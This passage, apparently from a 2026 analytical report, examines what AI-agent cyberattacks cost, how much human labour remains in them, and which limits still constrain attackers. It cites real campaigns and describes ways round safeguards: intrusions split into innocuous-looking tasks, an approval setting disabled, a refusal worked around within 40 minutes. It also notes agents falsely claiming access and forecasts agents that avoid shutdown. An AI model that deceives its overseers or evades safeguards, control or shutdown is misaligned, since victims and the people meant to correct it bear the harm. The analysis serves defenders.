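At that rate, a success on The Last Ones that cost $710 would cost about $55 a year later. Epoch AI's estimate is not specific to attacks, but AISI's costs for security tasks also fell. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which came out four months later, equivalent to a 15-fold fall in a year. DeepSeek V4-Pro did tasks for $0.28 that had cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 five months earlier.

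The fall in cost applies to a fixed level of skill. An attacker whose target requires the newest model pays that model's price, and may also give it a larger budget. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was not yet in use, but it was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves the strength of its keys. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

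At $60 an hour, $100,000 would pay a penetration tester for nearly ten months. But few penetration testers could do this work, and the specialists who can had examined HAWK without finding the attack. The $100,000 bought expertise that an attacker would have struggled to hire. It did not replace the researcher, and the result was a mathematical weakness, which is far from enough to break into a system.

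The HAWK work cost almost $1,700 an hour, 28 times as much as the more expensive version of ARTEMIS. An hour of agent work has no fixed price, because a buyer can run more agents or pay for more reasoning in the same hour. One discovery of this kind can also be used in many attacks. If 1,000 targets had relied on the same flawed method, the search would have cost $100 per target.

### Copies that share a blind spot

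A criminal group like Conti has to recruit every skilled employee, but a second copy of an agent needs no recruiting or training. It starts with the same skills as the first and costs about the same to run.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once on The Last Ones, an attacker would need nine attempts with the first version of Mythos Preview (30 percent chance of success per attempt), four with the later version (60 percent) and 29 with Kimi K3 (10 percent). If the attacker ran all 29 attempts at the same time, they would take only as long as the slowest one.

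Copies are not independent, however. Suppose there is a probability s that the target has no weakness this kind of agent can recognize, in which case every copy fails. Otherwise each copy succeeds with probability q. The chance of at least one success is then

(1 − s) × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

which can never exceed 1 − s. In the table, a single attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time in both columns. The second column assumes that 60 percent of targets are out of reach and that copies succeed half the time against the rest.

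| Attempts on one target | Independent attempts | Copies with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 40% |

After five attempts on a target, running more copies of the same model hardly helps. An attacker would do better to send the extra copies to other targets or try a different model on the same target.

ARTEMIS had such a blind spot. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface. ARTEMIS is bad at using such interfaces and reported only minor problems on the same system. Yet both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional gave up on because their browsers would not open its page. The professionals differed more from one another. Most of them found the same two flaws, but only one or two people found most of the others. Together they found 49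 flaws, but nobody found more than 13. No one has reported what ten copies of ARTEMIS would find.

When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints, it found all four of the human discoveries they tested it on, so it could exploit the flaws but had not known where to look. An operator could therefore make copies less alike by giving them different instructions, and using different models should help more. However, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that nearly all the systems could run on OpenAI's GPT models, so agents with different names may still share the same weaknesses. Criminals may choose different models than researchers do.

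An attacker with a fixed budget must also choose between many short attempts and one long one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that parallel attempts helped most with stand-alone questions and least with tasks in which the agent's changes to its environment persist. They compared these tasks in software, mathematics and medicine, not security, but an intrusion also depends on changes that persist, because progress on one machine opens the way to the next and a fresh copy of the agent has to start again.

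### How many copies an attacker can run

The group in the invented example above made 2,000 attempts a year. If each takes t hours and they are spread evenly over the 8,760 hours in a year, the average number of agents running at once is

2,000 × t / 8,760

A group that used to make 50 attempts a year could make 2,000 with a small number of agents running continuously. It would need 3.5 agents at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours per attempt on Zero Energy, or about ten at GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours.

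Running many agents at once matters more to an attacker who wants to hit many targets before defenders can react. All 2,000 attempts could finish within a few days if they started together, but providers limit how many tokens an account can use per minute. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used about 79,000 tokens a minute. An account with a hypothetical limit of 1 million could support 12 such agents, so 2,000 agents would need about 160 such accounts. An attacker using an open-weight model instead would have to own or rent enough chips to run all 2,000 agents. Chips and rate limits are therefore a serious obstacle to a sudden wave of attacks but only a minor one to a steady campaign.

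Banning an account ends every run on it at once, which can stop even a small campaign. Providers can also use training or filters to make a model refuse. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, and DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none. GPT-5.6 Sol refused that often even though the researchers had passed OpenAI's first level of identity checks before at least one run of each GPT-5.6 model. It had the lowest cost per solved challenge of any model, $0.42, because refusals cost almost nothing, but it solved fewer than 4 of the 39 challenges.

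Nobody can ban a user from a model that runs on the user's own machines. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If an attacker loses access to the best models, the cost of a successful attack depends on weaker ones, which succeeded in one of ten attempts on The Last Ones, compared with six or seven of ten for the best models.

Finally, someone may have to check the results. When AISI's engineers searched their own research platform for weaknesses, it took less than £150 in tokens for one model to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The whole project used less than £1,000. But the agents that read source code produced so many reports that sorting them became the most labor-intensive part of the work and took up the time of the team's most experienced engineers.

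Better models reduce the labor of checking an agent's findings. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview produces fewer false findings than earlier models, partly because it can write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. An attacker's agent can check its work in the same way, since a successful break-in proves that the exploit works. Checking takes longer when the agent must judge something it cannot test, such as whether the files it has copied are worth a ransom.

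## How much human work was left in reported attacks

Real attacks involve work that AISI's and Irregular's tests did not cover, such as finding victims and turning stolen access into money. It is hard to learn how much of this work people still do, because nobody who reports an attack sees all of it. An AI company sees what its customers ask its model to do, and an incident responder sees traces in the victim's network. Researchers who find an attacker's unprotected server can read the agents' instructions and logs. These records give the best view of what people and agents each did, but they come only from attackers careless enough to leave a server unprotected.

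### Two cases from 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. The agent looked for ways in, collected passwords and broke into networks. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of organizations that the criminal attacked unsuccessfully.

The second case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, was espionage against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a group working for the Chinese state and said only a few of the intrusions succeeded. According to Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, people set the goals and built software that split each intrusion into small tasks that looked like ordinary security work, and Claude Code then explored the networks, exploited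 weaknesses, moved between machines and collected data.

Anthropic estimated that agents did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people making decisions at only a few points. People also had to check the results, because the agents regularly claimed access they did not have or treated public information as a discovery. Someone had to test the stolen passwords and decide which findings were worth pursuing. Irregular says this checking slowed the campaign. Anthropic could count the steps its model took, but not the hours people spent working without it.

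### Spring and summer 2026

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal had developed with AI. The criminal planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google discovered it and may have prevented the attack.

The September 8 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign in which agents did much more. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), a suspected criminal first broke into an organization's cloud systems, then assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some prepared instructions. The agents scanned for targets and stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own errors as they worked. Google's investigators at Mandiant traced the campaign.

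According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the six hours included planning and building the campaign. A person who watched the whole campaign would have spent less than six hours on it, not counting the first break-in or the time spent writing the instructions. The number of victims is less clear, since a single organization can lose hundreds of credentials. Google said in September that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets.

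A reported July attack on Thailand's finance ministry left a fuller record. Searchlight Cyber, a security company, reports that the firm Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko found 585 files about the attack on an exposed server in Hong Kong, including logs from an open-source agent called Hermes. The attacker had turned off the setting that makes Hermes ask for approval before it runs dangerous commands, so the agent didn't have to wait for anyone, although a person may still have been watching. In the same month, an OpenAI agent that was being tested broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face, but no attacker had sent it.

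The Israeli firm Gambit Security documented two criminal campaigns about as large as the 2025 extortion case. In August 2026, it found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organizations. In September, it described a campaign in which agents helped attackers break into 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. Both figures appear in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report.

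A larger campaign began in late August, when attackers reached hundreds of organizations through flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports that the attackers probably used language models to build their exploits. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that they also used models to compile lists of targets. The number of victims is weak evidence that agents replaced skilled labor. One exploit works on many machines with the same flaw, so this was close to a scalable attack, and criminals carried out such attacks long before they had agents.

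### 1,200 websites in three weeks

The best evidence on human labor comes from a campaign in which agents worked on each target separately. *Inside Cairn* (2026), by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, follows up Gambit's September case. The attackers' tools included Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates agents working toward a goal. Anyone on the internet can open Cairn's control panel if its owner leaves it unprotected. Fagerland found more than 20 exposed panels that were probably in criminal use. Fourteen of them, with more than 1,100 attack projects, seemed to belong to the same Chinese-speaking attackers.

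Reuters independently reviewed the records and attributed the campaign to a single hacker, whose instructions totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Between September 25 and mid-October, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched for related systems and eventually got in through a control panel.

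The attackers had also automated part of the search for victims. Fagerland shows a typical task, which described its targets as real online shops in four countries, with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million. A program had already checked that each shop accepted orders. Herley's attackers had to guess from outside which targets were profitable. A shop that accepts orders probably handles card payments, and software can check thousands of shops for that.

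Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 of computing, from DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. About 8 percent of attempts succeeded, so computing cost about $4 per attempt and $50 per success. The invented group in the threat model had a realistic success rate of 10 percent, but its computing cost of $500 per attempt was more than a hundred times too high for this kind of target.

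A break-in here meant access to a website, which may be worth very little. SharkNinja, a maker of home appliances, said the agents had reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere had no sign that the agents had seen sensitive data, and Reuters could not establish how much the hacker had stolen from anyone. A profitable break-in could therefore cost far more than $50.

Some of the successes may also be false, because the panels show what the agents themselves recorded. Four companies acknowledged an incident, the engine maker Cummins was investigating one, and the other victims did not reply to Reuters. If a fifth of the recorded successes were false, the cost per success would rise only to about $62.

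### October and November 2026

Attackers targeting Japan used AI to very different degrees. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarizes what TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, learned from three exposed servers. On the first, an open-source program called CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents, from reconnaissance to the final report. In October, the agents tested at least 19 organizations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI found a report on each organization, all in the same format, which suggests that the program produced them with little human help. The number of successful break-ins is unknown.

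On the second server, a person led the attacks and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. On the third, an experienced attacker who had run at least six campaigns since January used AI only to develop tools and scripts. A count of "AI attacks" would include all three, although only the first shows agents replacing most of the human labor.

On November 16, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) changed its assessment of autonomous attacks. Google's analysts now believed they had found the first attack that AI had run from end to end, Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The system, exploit_agent, compares popular web software before and after a security fix, works out which flaw the fix removed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google found it on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims,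 which seemed to be mainly French media, entertainment and education websites. Neither Otto nor Riley gives the number of targets or victims.

Otto writes that no human was involved "at any stage of the intrusion", but someone had set the system up. Its configuration file has a Russian comment showing the user where to enter the keys that give access to the AI models. Information Age quotes a more limited claim by Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's authors, who called it the first example Google had identified of an attacker automating the work of finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. The computer scientist Craig Costello was more cautious and spoke only of "an attempted break-in". The stolen data supports Vanderlee's claim, but it doesn't show who did the work after the break-ins. The server held separate scripts for that work, which a person could have run.

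Ten days later, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre gave figures for the country's first confirmed attacks by AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the five attacks succeeded. Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. The victims, some of them small and medium-sized companies, had come forward voluntarily. Two days earlier, the agency had said that agents had broken into systems in every known case. It did not explain the change, but it may have received a report of a failed attack in between.

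The figure of four out of five overstates the agents' success rate because organizations are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. In the Cairn records, which include the failures, the success rate was 8 percent.

| Case | Human work known from the reports | Tried | Broken into | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, August 2025 | Ran the extortion | Unknown | At least 17 | AI company's records |
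| Espionage, November 2025 | Set goals, made key decisions, checked results | About 30 | A few | AI company's records |
| Stolen credentials, September 2026 | Made the first break-in, set up the agents | Unknown | Unknown | Investigation |
| Cairn, October 2026 | Wrote brief instructions, set up the supply of targets | Over 1,200 | Over 100 | Attackers' control panels |
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | Set up the program | At least 19 | Unknown | Attackers' server |
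| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Set up the system | Unknown | Unknown | Attackers' server |
| Switzerland, November 2026 | Unknown | 5 | 4 | Victims' reports |

### From a share of the steps to hours of work

Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent does not reveal the supervision hours per operation. The agents' share of the steps is

share = agent steps / (agent steps + human steps)

Agents' share of the steps in an attack can rise without saving anyone time. Suppose a person spends 30 hours on 100 steps. If agents take another 900 steps, their share is 90 percent. If they take 9,900, their share is 99 percent, but the person still works 30 hours. Agents tend to take many small steps, and the espionage campaign consisted of thousands of them. The steps left to people may also be the slow ones, such as checking whether a claimed success is real.

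The number of operations matters too, because they share the preparation. If setting up the agents takes F hours, each of n operations then needs s hours of attention, and h is the total human time per operation,

h = F / n + s

Suppose a campaign needs 300 hours of human preparation, plus half an hour of human attention per target. It would take 10.5 human hours per target with 30 targets but only 45 minutes per target with 1,200, even though the agents are no more autonomous.

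*Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's threat research group Talos, shows that preparation can take a lot of work. Talos collected logs that attackers' AI tools had left behind. One operator building a bulk email system gave orders as short as "u do it". But a substantial share of the sessions went into repairing problems the model had caused, and the operator had to point out delivery statistics that could not be right. Another attacker had approved 121 types of command in advance so that agents could collect passwords with few interruptions, but the resulting software still had features that did not work as described.

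Talos concludes that how much AI achieves depends largely on the attacker's own skill, which is good evidence that not just anyone can now run a large campaign. However, most of the work in these logs went into building tools. That work belongs to F, and a skilled person has to do it only once for many targets.

The Cairn campaign lasted three weeks, or 504 hours, which limits how much human supervision its 1,200 attempts could have received. One hacker who never slept could have spent at most 25 minutes on each attempt, and one working ten-hour days about ten minutes. Even five people working ten-hour days would have had less than an hour per attempt. Another 300 hours of preparation before September 25 would add only 15 minutes per attempt. SaferAI's model of ransomware groups assumes five person-days per attempt, which is far more, although a ransomware group needs to compromise more than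 a website.

At $60 an hour, ten minutes of supervision would cost $10, more than twice as much as the computing, and would raise the cost per success to about $170. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, quotes the computer scientist Varun Chandrasekaran as saying that the $50 figure "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation". That is still true at $170, provided that access to a typical shop is worth more.

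When computing is this cheap, human time can again limit the number of attacks. The hypothetical group of ten operators had 15,000 working hours and $1 million for computing. At $4 per attempt, the money would pay for 250,000 attempts a year, but at ten minutes each, the operators could supervise only 90,000. That is 1,800 times the 50 attempts they made by hand, though they would probably run out of suitable shops before reaching it.

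Some attackers don't pay for computing. SiliconANGLE reports that an attacker used a stolen access key to rent powerful processors at the victim's expense. It also reports that a China-linked group apparently ran open-weight models inside cloud accounts it had broken into. The person-led campaign that TrendAI found in Japan also targeted AI services to get computing cheaply. In October, attackers broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent the users' money. Forlini reports that the break-ins affected 1.4 percent of users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700.

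### Whether attacks and victims have increased

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, according to Otto. The monthly rate was 11 earlier in the year and averaged 8 in 2025. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, only about 0.2 percent of months would have 22 or more, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But zero-days are not fully independent (attackers used the two PaperCut flaws together), and one month of data is too little to establish a trend. Investigators may also have become better at finding exploited zero-days.

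The count is also a poor measure of the number of attacks, because a spy may use a zero-day against one target and a criminal may use another against thousands. It also leaves out attacks that don't use zero-days, which agents can increase too. The exploit_agent system works from flaws that already have a fix, and Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find exploiting such flaws more efficient than looking for unknown ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that recent attackers have used old weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and missing login checks.

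The British agency has seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September 2026, according to The Hacker News. Italy's incident response team has observed AI agents break into many systems within a few hours. The Swiss agency says the number of AI attack tools that anyone can access online has nearly doubled since October, though this doesn't measure how many attacks took place.

None of these figures totals victims or losses, so they can't show whether harm has risen at the same rate as the number of zero-days. Part of the rise in AI-assisted attacks may come from existing criminals changing their methods. If a group used to break into 20 companies a year by hand and now breaks into 20 with agents, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises by 20 but the number of victims doesn't change. A useful count would have to include attacks without AI and use the same definition before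 and after agents became common.

Losses may also come later than break-ins. Fagerland thinks the Cairn attackers wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems so they could make money from it later. If so, a count of losses for the autumn of 2026 would miss most of the damage from that campaign.

### Failed exploits, noisy agents and interested reporters

Much of what attackers produce with AI does not work. After the makers of PHP, a widely used web programming language, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. The number of exploits in circulation is therefore a poor measure of the number of successful attacks. Most attempts by the Cairn agents also failed (more than nine in ten), but each cost $4, so the hacker could afford the failures.

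Google also found that agents running without restrictions leave a noisy trail, which makes them easier to detect. But the Italian team warns that each of an agent's actions looks like normal traffic. Both can be true, because the number, timing and order of actions can reveal an attack even if no single action does.

If agents are noisier than people, investigators will notice them more often, and published cases will overstate agents' share of all attacks. Evidence from exposed servers may also miss state attackers. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the open panels and assumes that state attackers know how to protect theirs. Attackers' own claims don't correct these biases, since they are "not always" truthful, according to France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2026).

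Most of the organizations behind these reports sell security or AI. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted the company's own defense product on the same day Google announced the first fully automated attack. NorForge, Gambit and TrendAI also sell to companies that fear such attacks. Anthropic's reports embarrass the company but also advertise how capable its models are.

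These interests are a reason to look for independent confirmation. The Cairn campaign is the best confirmed, because Reuters checked the attackers' records and several victims acknowledged incidents. The Swiss, Italian and British agencies have no product to sell, but they have published few details about individual attacks. The claim that exploit_agent worked without a person at any stage depends on Google's reading of one server, so it is less certain than the Cairn figures.

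## Which limits remain and whom they hold back

The Cairn agents broke into more than 100 companies in three weeks, but nobody has established how much money the hacker made. An attack usually takes work besides the break-in. Once agents can break in with little human labor, the number of attacks that achieve their purpose depends on the scarcest of the other things an attacker needs.

Suppose skilled work takes up a share f of the human time in an operation, and agents reduce that work to 1/k of what it was. The same people can then run more operations by a factor of

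1 / ((1 − f) + f / k)

If f is 80 percent and k is 10, they can run 3.6 times as many. If agents do all the skilled work, f/k falls to zero and the factor is five. Better hacking can't raise it further, because the other 20 percent of the time goes to something else. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

The hypothetical group in the threat model had enough labor for 100 times as many attempts, because its human hours fell from 300 to 3 per attempt. But those 3 hours cover only supervision. If each success takes another 60 hours of negotiating with the victim and moving the money, and one attempt in ten succeeds, the average attempt takes 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 9 hours. Two thirds of that time is spent on negotiating and moving the money, and the group's 15,000 hours cover about 1,670 attempts instead of 5,000.

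Agents may take over some of that work too, and attackers can pay other people to do it. Other limits have little to do with working hours. For example, negotiating faster doesn't help an attacker whose victim won't pay.

### Turning access into money

Long before there were agents, thieves with stolen bank passwords could see the money in an account but couldn't easily keep what they took. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from a US rule that limits a bank customer's loss from electronic theft to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. Banks can afford that guarantee only if they can reverse transfers that require nothing but a password. Otherwise a dishonest customer could send money to a friend, report a theft and get a refund.

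Thieves usually get around this with a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on in a form that banks can't reverse. Mules often believe they have a real job handling payments. A thief might transfer $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 abroad. When the victim reports the theft, the bank takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The victim has then lost nothing, but the mule has lost the $8,100 that went to the thief.

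Stolen passwords were plentiful, but most mules handled only one transfer. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days. At that rate, its owners would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use them all. Cisco estimated that there could be 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. Prices also suggested that mules were scarcer than passwords. A password sold for at most about 5 percent of the money in the account, which left the rest for whoever could withdraw it.

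Thieves also preferred accounts that made it easy to move money. In 2007, PayPal handled $12 billion in payments and was the target of 40 percent of phishing sites. Four investment firms that together managed more than $4 trillion attracted less than 1 percent of phishing attacks. In the earlier *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small drop in stolen passwords would not reduce fraud. By the same reasoning, agents that stole ten times as many passwords would not increase fraud unless they also found more mules. The argument covers only US consumers' bank accounts, and some of the figures come from security companies.

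Ransomware avoids the mule problem because the victim makes the payment, and no bank can reverse a transfer of cryptocurrency. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* notes that ransomware groups still mostly use bitcoin, while the companies behind some other digital currencies can freeze criminals' funds. But attackers still need the victim to agree to pay, and far fewer victims now do. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that 78.9 percent of victims paid in 2022, 63.8 percent in 2024 and 28.8 percent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

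Ransomware groups claimed 50 percent more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but total payments fell by 8 percent to about $820 million (Bashir, 2026). Income per claimed attack therefore fell by 39 percent. Both totals are uncertain. Google found that some groups invent or exaggerate their claims, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* says the payment total could reach $900 million or more as Chainalysis identifies further payments. At $900 million, total income would be about the same as in 2024, but income per claimed attack would still be a third lower.

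Nobody can check whether a criminal has deleted stolen data, which is one reason not to pay. Coveware, which helps victims of extortion, gives two examples in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). When police took down the LockBit group in 2024, they found that it had kept the data of victims who had paid. In June 2026, attackers stole customer data from the software company Klue. After someone had apparently paid for its deletion, a second criminal group turned out to have kept samples. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15 percent of Coveware's clients paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. The figure was 19 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. If agents bring more attackers into the same networks, paying any one of them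 will be worth even less.

Low payment rates are a bigger problem for attackers who rely on skilled people than for those who use agents. The median ransom among Coveware's clients was $150,000. If 15 percent of victims pay that much, an average break-in earns $22,500. In the invented example, each break-in cost $45,000 with people and $6,800 with agents. Adding 60 hours of negotiation at $60 an hour raises these costs to $48,600 and $10,400. At this payment rate, attackers who rely on people would lose money, while those who use agents would still profit. The calculation is crude, since the median covers all kinds of ransom and the costs are invented, but it suggests that extortion may now stay profitable even when most victims refuse to pay.

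Smaller companies may also pay more often than these averages suggest. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes how the Akira group attacked many mid-sized companies cheaply. Akira demanded less than groups that target large companies, but an above-average share of its victims paid.

Laundering the money looks like a weaker limit. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Ransom payments equal about 1 percent of the total, so extortionists are unlikely to run out of launderers soon. Thieves who steal cryptocurrency directly also don't need a victim to agree to pay. North Korea took about 59 percent of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, according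 to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025).

Other criminals can already buy break-ins cheaply. The average price of access to a victim fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026). As with bank passwords, the low price suggests that many criminals have more trouble profiting from access than getting it. But sellers may offer only a first foothold, and the buyer still needs skilled people or agents to take over the rest of the network.

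### Models, chips and physical access

Hard targets require a strong model. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that Anthropic gave only selected companies access to Mythos Preview. This restriction delays other users, but AISI found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months. Safeguards on public models can fail much sooner. CSIS describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 in which the attacker had a live attack under way 40 minutes after Claude Code refused to help.

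Chips matter most to attackers who want to run thousands of agents at once or spend heavily on one difficult target. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that computing power helps adversaries train better models and get more out of them, so it recommends keeping export controls. Such controls would hardly have affected the Cairn campaign, which used about $5,000 of computing.

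An agent also can't walk into a building, which matters when a network has no outside connection and an attacker has to get a device inside or place a receiver nearby. Isolating a network in this way is a strong defense, but few organizations use it outside classified work. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, the institute's 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues on agents that run whole campaigns, cites a survey in which only 16 percent of organizations had isolated their industrial and safety systems.

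Some criminals do turn up in person. Coveware reports that members of the Silent Ransom group posed as IT support staff, walked into law offices and persuaded employees to let them use a computer. Large payments from law firms to the group helped push the average ransom to $1.88 million, so a visit can be worth the risk. But each visit requires a person, who can be filmed and arrested, and AI agents don't make such people easier to recruit.

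Destroying machinery is harder than gaining access to its controls. Many plants have mechanical protections, such as pressure relief valves, that no software can switch off. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, reportedly needed similar equipment for destructive tests. Attackers who tried to cause an explosion at a Saudi petrochemical plant accidentally shut it down twice, which led to their discovery. An agent can rehearse a break-in on a copy of a network, but a simulation of industrial machinery is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real equipment.

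Attackers don't need this kind of testing to cause temporary disruption. Ee and colleagues point out that a plant can take weeks to recover if an attacker erases the software on its control equipment, because engineers often have to restore each device separately. The cost of test equipment therefore protects plants better against explosions than against long shutdowns.

### What a target is worth and who wants to attack it

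Cheap break-ins also change how attackers find victims worth extorting. They can break in first and then read the files, whereas Herley assumed they had to guess from outside. Suppose 1 company in 100 is worth extorting and an attacker can't tell which one from outside. Finding it takes about 100 successful break-ins. That would cost $5,000 at the Cairn campaign's $50 per success, compared with $4.5 million at the $45,000 per success that the invented group paid without AI. The attacker would also collect the examples of good and bad victims that Herley thought criminals could rarely get.

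Someone still has to decide which files are valuable, and spies may benefit most if agents can do it. Ee and colleagues expect agents to sort files on the victim's machines and send back only the valuable ones, which would save analysts' time and attract less attention than copying everything.

The main limit on sabotage by states is often a lack of motive. In one dataset that Ee and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of publicly attributed state operations were espionage, and only 11 percent were serious attempts to degrade a target. Cyber operations between rival states also rarely won political concessions, succeeding only 4 percent of the time between 2000 and 2014. A destructive attack also reveals the attacker's foothold, which the victim can then remove. In peacetime, cheaper labor is therefore more likely to increase spying than sabotage.

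War changes this. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article in which Ee and colleagues summarize their report for the institute, cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Within weeks, Russian cyberattacks became cruder as the attackers used up what they had prepared. Russia clearly wanted to continue, and Ee and colleagues attribute the decline partly to its lack of a large standing force of operators. Agents could have filled that gap, although missiles did far more damage than hacking throughout.

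Extremists who want to cause harm don't need to make money and, unlike states at peace, don't need to fear diplomatic consequences. Most are held back mainly by a lack of skilled people. Agents remove that limit, but the physical obstacles to large-scale destruction remain.

| Remaining limit | Whom it restricts most | Whom it restricts least |
|---|---|---|
| Getting victims to pay | Extortionists | Spies, saboteurs, cryptocurrency thieves |
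| The newest models and many chips | Groups without state support that attack hard targets | The US and China, and criminals with easy targets |
| Physical access | Anyone working only from abroad | Agencies with people near the target |
| Equipment for destructive tests | Extremists and criminals | Large states |
| Judging what a target is worth | Criminals who have to choose before breaking in | Spies with assigned targets |
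| Willingness to attack | States that fear retaliation | Extremists |

### Whether states come first

Ee and colleagues give the most detailed forecast of who will adopt agents and when. They define a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent as a system that can, without supervision, run an entire operation that would otherwise take ten experienced hackers several months and up to $1 million. Such a team is RAND's third level of attacker. The system must also maintain its own servers, obtain computing power and avoid being shut down.

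Ee and colleagues expect the United States and China to be first because an early system might cost tens of millions of dollars and need experts and classified data. Governments can also ask their own AI companies for models without safeguards. In an illustrative timeline, countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea follow one to three years later, possibly with organized criminals. After three to seven years, most technically skilled individuals could run such a system for a few thousand dollars. The leading states may decide against full autonomy because early systems are unreliable or because the advantage would not last.

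They estimate that the first such systems will appear between 2028 and 2030. This assumes that an agent must complete, with 50 percent reliability, tasks that take a person one month, or 192 hours. For software engineering, they start from METR's figure of 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, which puts the date in late 2028 if each doubling takes seven months. For security tasks, they start from 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025, so reaching 192 hours takes 7.2 doublings, which puts the date in spring 2030 if each takes eight months.

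Progress has been faster than this. The 4.2-month doubling time implied by METR's later results moves the software estimate to about September 2027, and AISI's 4.7 months moves the security estimate to the spring of 2028. The security date may be earlier still, since Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in security skills. AISI already estimates 14 hours at 80 percent reliability for the best models with a large token budget. If that figure describes mid-2026, models would reach 192 hours around the end of 2027.

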